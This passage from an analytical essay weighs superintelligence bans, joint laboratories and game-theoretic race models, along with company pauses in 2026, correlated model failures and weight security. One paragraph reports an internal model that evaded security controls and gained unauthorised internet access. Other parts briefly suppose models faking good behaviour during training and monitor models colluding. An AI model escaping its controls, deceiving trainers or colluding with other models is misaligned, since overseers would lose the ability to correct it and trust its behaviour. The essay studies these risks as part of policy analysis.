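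This is mainly a change of emphasis, since the 2023 treaty already banned superintelligence. The MAGIC plan used a ban to give one laboratory time to work, but his recent articles present the ban as the goal. His claim that slowing down would do nothing is too strong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2040*, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems of superintelligence, and Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. If safety research continues during the delay, the risk should fall, though perhaps not enough.

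Some legislators support a ban. Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 members of its two houses have urged the prime minister to support a ban and an international agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would set prison terms of up to 20 years for violations and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

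Punto Informatico's *Fino a 20 anni di prigione a chi sviluppa una superintelligenza* reported that this bill defines superintelligence by its abilities, as AI that surpasses humans in most areas or could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is easier to explain than a FLOP threshold, but a developer might learn only after training a model that it had broken the law. The bill would therefore also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator was operating.

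In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes that Britain first ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states. A British ban would show that such a law is possible, but it would not restrain the leading developers until their own governments joined the coalition.

### Whether to exempt a joint laboratory

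Hausenloy and colleagues want to exempt MAGIC from the cap because somebody has to find safe designs, but an exemption is hard to defend wherever the cap is set. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, states will want to exceed it for their own projects and will ask why only MAGIC may do so. If the cap is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, MAGIC can't be sure either. An exemption may also make the ban less acceptable. It is easier for a government to tell its citizens that certain research is too dangerous for anyone than to explain why it is too dangerous for their own scientists but acceptable in a laboratory their country does not control.

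Defenders of an exemption can reply that one experiment slightly above the cap, in a very secure laboratory, might be worth a small risk that would be unacceptable if 50 companies took it. The comparison with pathogen laboratories supports this reply only where an accident would be survivable, so it does not apply to a system that might kill everyone if it escaped once.

MIRI's agreement is more flexible than Yudkowsky and Soares's position on joint laboratories. Its technical body may allow training above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the body's head considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. Researchers might therefore get permission to exceed the cap for a particular experiment, but not in general. They would have to persuade officials whose main job is to enforce the cap, whereas MAGIC's managers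 would be responsible for making progress.

Much safety research would not need an exception, because scientists could still study models trained before the agreement. The usefulness of this research depends on whether its findings apply to much more capable models, and nobody can confirm that without building them.

### How a halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have been solving problems for years and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should be strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. Governments should have set up a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, war or the concentration of power.

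A halt could therefore come before a joint developer instead of replacing it. MAGIC would start its laboratory and its ban together, while MIRI would postpone building superintelligence until people knew much more. With MIRI's approach, no large laboratory would be pressing for permission to continue, but the future project would have to recruit experts after a long period in which few people had worked on frontier AI.

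Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks any ban of this kind leads to such a project. He asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first, and his answer, as Marketing AI Institute reported it, is that governments would have to approve an official institution to build it. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" because governments also control armies and police.

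He is right that the MIRI plan includes something similar. The plan's supporters can reply that researchers would first have years to test their methods on weaker systems, and governments would have time to design checks on the project's power. These preparations would reduce the uncertainty but could not remove the risk in the first real attempt.

The conditions for lifting a ban are also vague. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported on an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition that would be lifted only after broad scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". In a poll published with the letter, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Under MIRI's agreement, only the Executive Council could lift the ban, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely.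 This protects the ban from commercial pressure, but it also lets a country that expects to lose the next race prevent the ban from being lifted even when that would be safe.

Progress might also jump when the ban ended. Chip factories could keep producing under supervision, so the world might have far more computing power than before. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of capacity could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The restrictions on algorithm and chip research would make the jump smaller. Governments could also raise the limit gradually, with tests after each increase, but not if the agreement collapsed.

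Destroying the chips and the factories would make a collapse of the treaty less dangerous, because a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. They rely instead on inspections and a rule that a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving and then remove or disable its large clusters.

### What a halt would cost

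A halt would delay benefits as well as dangers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an article by Miotti, points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against it. AI might also help with asteroids, climate change and famine, so stopping it could leave humanity without tools it needs to survive.

Scher and colleagues argue that defences may arrive too late. A terrorist needs only one working virus, while a government has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Under MIRI's agreement people could still use existing models, and scientists could build specialised systems for drug discovery or climate research. But these systems might not replace everything better general-purpose models could do, and MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value. People who die of a disease during a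 20-year halt cannot benefit from a cure found afterwards. A halt is worth that loss if it prevents a substantial risk of extinction, but it is much harder to justify if the risk is remote.

The restrictions could also slow safety research. Alignment researchers often learn by training models in new ways, and the same techniques can make models more capable. The technical body would have to decide which experiments to allow, and cautious officials might refuse some that would have helped end the halt sooner.

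Watching researchers is the most troubling part of the plan. A compute agreement needs inspectors in data centres, but MIRI would also have governments monitor researchers. Governments could interview scientists who had worked in restricted fields and track where they were employed. American and Chinese auditors might work inside organisations close to the forbidden research. Members would have to stop people from using, publishing or teaching banned methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. The number under some form of supervision could be much larger, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

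Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, and they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might come to control superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer a halt to an unregulated race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a strict licensing system, which might prevent the same concentration of power without supervising so many scientists.

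The precedents for controlling research are mixed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid its nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, which is much less oppressive than threatening them with prison. The American government treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996, but by then it had already failed to restrict access to RSA. Since 1946, American law has also made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a law violates freedom of speech, and a ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question.

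## Would fewer developers mean less racing?

A halt treaty would end the race by forbidding it. Plans that let development continue have to make the race less dangerous, and reducing the number of rivals is one way to do that. MAGIC and MacAskill's coalition both depend on the assumption that a developer without close rivals would take more care. Researchers have tested this assumption with simple models, and the leading companies supplied some evidence in 2026.

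### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later work on AI races often cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

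Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can finish first only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*. It compares two payoffs:

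- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- If it cuts its safety just far enough to win, it succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is worth the same amount.

The follower benefits from cutting safety only if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *D*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is min(1, *D*/*e*), the same result Armstrong and colleagues give.

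With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. This happens even though one team is clearly ahead and both want to avoid a disaster.

A merger can make the leading team safer. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If the top two merge, and the merged team is only as capable as the better of them was, its lead over the remaining rival is 0.5 and its safety rises to 0.5. Merging the two weaker teams would achieve nothing unless it made them more capable, which would make the race worse. Safety depends on the leader's distance from its nearest rival, which the number of teams affects only indirectly.

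An agreement that lowered *e* from 1 to 0.4 would also raise safety to 0.5 (0.2/0.4) without a merger. The losers would have to mind losing much less, perhaps because the winner had promised them a share of the profits and some protection. MacAskill's free shares for outside states and O'Keefe's benefit-sharing would both work this way if the losers trusted the promise.

### Adding a minimum standard

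The original model has no regulator. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds inspectors who hold both teams to a minimum safety level, *m*. Within the rules, the follower can no longer go below *m*, so it cannot overtake a leader whose safety is *m* + *D* or less. It also does not want to overtake a leader whose safety is *D*/*e* or less, even when it could. The leader therefore sets its safety at the higher of these two levels, up to the maximum of 1, which gives min(1, max(*D*/*e*, *m* + *D*)).

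| Situation | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Minimum (*m*) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original race | 0.2 | 1 | none | 0.2 |
| Merger of the top two teams | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| Agreement that reduces enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | none | 0.5 |
| Verified minimum standard | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Same standard, with a shortfall of 0.1 that inspectors miss | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 in effect | 0.6 |
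| Merger and verified standard | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The standard beats the merger in this example because the standard is strict. If *m* were below 0.3, the merger would be better. The standard also helps most when the teams are evenly matched, because without it a team with no lead would have a safety level of zero.

The extension overstates what regulation can do by assuming that inspectors can measure a developer's safety level, meaning its probability of avoiding disaster. Nobody can measure that for a frontier model. Inspectors can check whether a company ran certain tests, guarded its weights or waited a certain number of weeks, but a company can do all of this and still build something dangerous. A merger does not depend on such measurements, although the merged developer would still have to judge its own safety.

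### More rivals and more information

For larger groups, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters in the race compared with cutting safety. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
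| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row. When all capabilities are known, this happens because the best two teams are usually closer together. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. Outside that case, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge.

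They also found, less expectedly, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut safety, whereas for a team without any information, each small cut brings only a slightly better chance of winning and a greater risk of disaster if it wins.

This seems to count against inspections, which every arrangement in this dispute needs, but each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product, one can build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes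 mutual restraint harder to sustain.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examined firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. If the delay is short enough, this temptation disappears.

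An inspectorate could take account of both results by promptly telling every developer whether the others had kept to the limits, while keeping secret how close any of them was to a breakthrough. Separating information about compliance from information about progress would be imperfect, since the size of a training run reveals something about the model. Developers also learn a lot about released models from public test scores, so secrecy would mainly protect unreleased work.

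### What newer models change

The 2013 model is heavily simplified. It assumes that the race has a single finish line, that the losers' systems are harmless, that safety research does not improve with time, and that merging costs nothing. It also counts any success as a good outcome, whatever the winner does with its power. A critique in Lawfare rejects the idea of a finish line and adds that rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI advances, so a developer that races ahead often speeds up its rivals. If that is right, a merged developer would find it hard to keep the lead that is supposed to make it careful.

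In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Delay usually reduces the risk because safety knowledge accumulates. But a lab that reaches the more advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and it considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

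| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, labs race less when there are fewer of them. Going from three labs to two helps almost as much as a common rule that can delay each lab by at most a year. A stronger common rule helps far more than either and keeps all three labs in business.

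The reason is that a racing lab requires a larger reduction in hazard to accept one more month of delay. The month must lower the total hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win the prize (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5 with three labs). For three labs, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all labs move together, so none gains on another, and the required reduction is only *r*, or 0.25%.

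Gan uses the formula to compare racing with a common rule, but it also covers a monopoly. If *N* is 1, the second term disappears and the hurdle is again *r*, so a single developer would move exactly as slowly as several developers under a common rule. On this reasoning, a monopoly has no advantage over a common rule in preventing racing, except that it may be easier to enforce or harder to undo.

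However, the rule has to limit speed. Gan also calculates what happens if regulators require all three labs to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, without limiting research. The labs raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served their customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, a smaller drop than if the labs had not sped up. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord, which requires audits but doesn't limit speed. This is a serious objection to agreements that contain only safety standards. The simple extension above misses it because a team in that model cannot respond to a stricter standard by working faster.

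These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he chooses κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes them spend that much. Under the best common rule, labs would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which in practice would be close to a halt treaty. The calculation also leaves out what customers would lose.

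Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She and her colleagues see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. They also think a cautious public project could help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

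Some newer work suggests that rivals can restrain themselves without a merger or a regulator. In the September paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms always race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing can only make them worse off, so they slow down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that a firm may delay its own product to learn from a rival's mistakes. Such a delay protects against mistakes that the rival survives.

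*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little experimental evidence. Participants took account of their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This fits the 2013 model, in which the follower faces the same temptation. But the participants were volunteers playing a game, so the experiment cannot show how strong the temptation would be for a company deciding whether to train a model.

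### One Western project and China

A coalition would remove domestic rivals but not the most important foreign one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this situation and finds the effect on racing unclear.

They expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams within one project may compete with each other, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety. Companies examine rivals' systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A merger would remove these incentives along with the harmful ones.

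Between the United States and China, the size of the lead matters most, as it does in the 2013 model. A project that combined all the West's AI chips might build a longer lead and then slow down, as MacAskill hopes. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why it might fail:

- China might combine its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, so that the lead stayed the same or shrank.
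- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing companies.
- China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.
- China would have a stronger motive to steal the model weights, although the project would probably guard them better.
- A government that had merged its companies in order to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

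Their best guess is that centralisation would intensify racing with China. They think it would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they could easily be wrong. For example, if China lacked the chips to respond, one project might lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.

The earlier example shows how much a merger's effect on safety depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the third team, with capability 0.4, is Chinese. If the two American teams merge and nothing else changes, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If China reacts by pooling its efforts and reaches 0.6, safety is only 0.3. If it steals enough to reach 0.8, safety falls to 0.1, half its level before the merger.

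The merger may also end the wrong rivalry. Suppose the second American team would not greatly mind losing to the first, so its enmity is 0.4, while the Chinese team's enmity is 1. If the leader is 0.2 ahead of its American rival and 0.5 ahead of the Chinese team, it can maintain a safety level of 0.2/0.4 against the first and 0.5/1 against the second. Both equal 0.5, so merging the American teams would still leave the leader at 0.5. After the merger, the leader would be safer only with a larger lead over China or less hostility between the two countries.

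The estimates by Finke and by Scher and colleagues put China six or seven months behind the United States. Dario Amodei says in 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that the gap among American frontier companies is usually only a few months. Merging these companies might therefore put the leader six or seven months ahead of its nearest rival, up from perhaps two or three.

That would be a real improvement, but six or seven months is not long. In Gan's calculations, even a one-year delay leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, and his model has no foreign rival to limit the delay. Rivals can also shorten the lead at little cost through distillation, and a thief who copied the weights would eliminate it at once.

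Nobody has tested how China would respond to a merger, because no government has attempted one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which agrees with Hadshar and Davidson's guess. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about any two states. In its model, a catastrophe would hit both states whoever caused it, so their choice whether to race depends on the fear of coming second and not on the risk of catastrophe. That seems right only if one state's restraint would barely change the chance of catastrophe, and with two leading powers, one's restraint might change that chance a lot.

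*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard and finds that self-interest can lead states to a moratorium. This depends largely on how much worse it is to lose a safe race than to win one, which works like enmity in the 2013 model. MacAskill's offers to outside states might reduce that difference. A Western project that made no such offer would leave the hostility unchanged, and might increase it if its founders presented the project as a way to beat China.

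### What the companies did in 2026

The leading companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the models. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the 2013 model follows nearly the same rule, taking few precautions when its lead is small.

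By August the race seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down.

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI gives up less by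 doing this than it would by delaying development, but if the evaluators can report freely, each company will find it easier to tell whether the other is slowing down.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models the same month. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had evaded security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The episode shows that a leading company will stop for a while after losing control of a model. It is weaker evidence about racing, because the incident gave OpenAI reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

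Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is a better test. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay might last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable.

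According to the simplest models, a company with close rivals should not pause for six weeks, because that is a large part of a lead of two or three months. But the pause may set the company back less than this suggests. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research would continue and make up for some of the delay. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a share offering less than two weeks earlier, so it could better afford to wait than most companies.

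The company's shares rose 16% on the day, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article. A broker recommended the shares the same day and they entered an important index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Any loss of customers would show only later, perhaps in the second half of 2027 if the delay continued. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down suits the laboratories financially because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, part of this restraint is ordinary cost control and may end when a competitor finds a cheaper way to improve its models.

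The models differ on whether one company's restraint spreads to others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a company convincingly commits to restraint. In Gan's main calculation, rivals do not respond to a small step and only partly match a large one. OpenAI responded within hours with an essay proposing a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. It also asked for common standards, so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control. None of this commits OpenAI to delaying a particular model, so the episode looks more like Gan's prediction so far, although a few days is too short a time to judge.

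The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that the safety measures companies had adopted voluntarily were effective over the long term. Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply. He wants Congress to make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the wait, and could forbid companies to train or release models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards.

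A law would also remove an obstacle to private agreements. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Not everyone in the industry wants a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, and Nvidia would get fewer chip orders if developers built fewer new models.

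Amodei's law would put every American company under the same speed limit while leaving them separate, which in Gan's model works as well as merging them. But a binding limit would shrink the American lead over China. A 90-day waiting period for each new model would take about three months off that lead of six or seven months, unless Chinese developers waited too.

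## Would one developer make accidents and loss of control less likely?

A developer without rivals can take its time, but it can still misjudge a model, secure it poorly or fail to notice that the model is pursuing aims nobody intended. To consider accidents separately from racing, suppose that no developer is in a hurry. The number of developers still affects how many chances there are for something to go wrong and who can notice and respond.

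### One chance of disaster or five

If five developers each have a 3% chance of a catastrophic failure over the period when AI first becomes powerful enough to cause one, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. The 3% is only an illustration, since nobody can measure this risk. A single developer as careful as each of the five would face a risk of 3%. Even if it were four times as likely to fail, its 12% risk would still be slightly lower than the five developers' combined 14%.

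Real developers' failures would probably not be independent. The companies hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and train models in similar ways, so they may overlook the same problem. The table divides each developer's 3% into a part from a flaw that all five share, which makes them all fail together, and a part from the developer's own flaws.

| Share of each developer's risk that comes from a common flaw | At least one of five fails | At least three of five fail |
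|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 0.03% |
| Half | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Four-fifths | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| All | 3.0% | 3.0% |

For a given risk per developer, shared flaws make it less likely that at least one of the five fails, because they have fewer separate ways to go wrong. If half of each developer's risk comes from shared flaws, a single developer is safer as long as its risk is less than about three times that of each of the five. If four-fifths comes from shared flaws, its risk has to be less than about twice that of each.

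All of this assumes that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The right-hand column instead assumes that developers whose AI still works can contain the others' failures if they are in the majority. On that assumption, five independent developers are about a hundred times safer than one. A shared flaw removes most of this protection, because the AI of the developers who would contain the failures fails too.

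The other developers may contain some failures but not others. They would have to contain about 79% of failures for five independent developers to be as safe as one. That seems possible if a misaligned system needs months to gather money and computers, but not if it can release an engineered virus before anyone responds. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that favours several centres of AI development, concedes that the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattacks could let many actors threaten civilisation.

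The risk may also depend on the number of dangerous models rather than the number of developers, since it arises whenever someone trains or uses a new model that could cause a catastrophe. If each such model carries an independent 3% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% whether one developer builds five models or five developers build one each. A monopoly therefore reduces the risk only if it builds fewer dangerous models or learns enough from each to make the next one safer.

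### Whether developers would make the same mistakes

AI companies combine several safety methods in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the methods failing independently. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time, and did so independently, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same circumstances, all ten would fail together 10% of the time.

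Dung and Mai check seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The cheapest methods have nearly the same weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In another, a second AI does the rating, and in a third, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. All three could fail if the model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it.

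Methods that sacrifice more capability share fewer weaknesses with these. "Scientist AI", for example, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, but for the foreseeable future it would probably be less capable than ordinary models. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests more on theory than on experiment.

If they are right, five companies that all use the cheap methods would provide much less variety than one might expect from five companies. Dung and Mai think a publicly funded project might be better able to afford the expensive methods. But if a monopoly relied on a single approach and that approach failed, no other developer would have a tested alternative ready.

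A single developer could try to preserve a variety of approaches internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, with teams merging only when one direction looks particularly promising. The developer would then pursue several ideas at once, but the same managers would decide which ones went into the finished model.

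Studies of existing models also suggest that different companies' systems make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was about seven points.

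Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that conclusions about excessive agreement also depend on what researchers count as independence and which models and questions they include. None of these studies measured alignment failures, which could be more or less similar across models than wrong answers on a test.

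The similarity also matters to another argument for several developers, that AI systems of different design could check one another. Developers already use some models to monitor others, but two models with the same origin might share blind spots or even collude. A model that another company trained separately should provide a more independent check.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from its own company or family. An outside model is therefore a somewhat better checker, but it can't replace people who can find the right answer by other means. One developer could build two systems with different designs, but the same management would choose both designs and decide what to do when the systems disagreed.

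### Deciding to stop

MacAskill's main safety argument for a monopoly is that it could pause during an intelligence explosion. Some of this advantage would remain even if rival developers weren't racing, because evidence of danger may be ambiguous and careful developers can read it differently. If each developer has a 90% chance of recognising that it should stop, there is only a 59% chance that five deciding independently will all stop. The most optimistic developer determines the outcome, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

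A regulator that could order all five developers to stop would remove this difference, because stopping would again take only one decision. The regulator could also consult five sets of test results, whereas a monopoly's managers would see only their own.

Pooling safety staff under one developer might improve their judgment. Competing companies pay separate teams to study the same problems and keep some of the results secret, whereas one developer's staff could study every failure and near miss. Pooling would help most if safety research lacks people or information. If it lacks ideas, many groups working separately may do better, as the MAGIC proposal itself acknowledges.

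Forethought expects a joint project to be bureaucratic. A large bureaucracy could cause accidents, because an engineer who notices something alarming may be many levels below anyone with the authority to act. But slow procedures can also prevent rash decisions, so bureaucracy is dangerous mainly when it delays warnings more than it delays new training runs.

The coalition's larger training runs would bring dangerous abilities sooner, and might also bring them in bigger jumps. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, company policies in 2025 required new tests whenever effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, had doubled at OpenAI, quadrupled at Anthropic or grown sixfold at Google DeepMind. A run ten times larger than the last would exceed all three limits. The coalition could stop partway to test the model, but researchers would still have less time to study each level of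 ability before reaching the next. A world monopoly such as MAGIC would not need such large runs because it would have no rivals to outpace.

### Guarding the weights

A thief needs to steal model weights from only one developer. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. Thieves could also target the company with the weakest defences.

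Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, agree that one project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and better access to government protection. But other weak points, such as employees and buildings, increase as a project grows. A project much bigger than the companies it replaced could give thieves more ways in than all of those companies combined.

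One project would also be a more attractive target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson are therefore unsure whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. They expect a merger to protect better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack.

A successful theft from a monopoly might also do more damage. The thief would have the most advanced AI in the world, and only the victim would be in a position to respond. If the thief had instead robbed one of five similar companies, the other four could roughly match the stolen model, and their models might help with defence.

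Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. This is a good reason to involve governments, but they could protect five companies as well as one, or set strict security standards and make the companies pay to meet them. However, if all five relied on the same government system, a flaw in it could expose them all.

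### Checks inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how an American government monopoly on AGI could avoid a catastrophe. She takes no position on whether to create one. Her seven safeguards would have to do much of the work that competitors, outside auditors and regulators do when there are several developers:

- **Information escalation:** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after every large increase in compute and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative.
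- **Pause protocols:** Staff could stop a training run, and managers would need evidence of safety to restart it.
- **Board oversight:** Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to forbid training or internal use.
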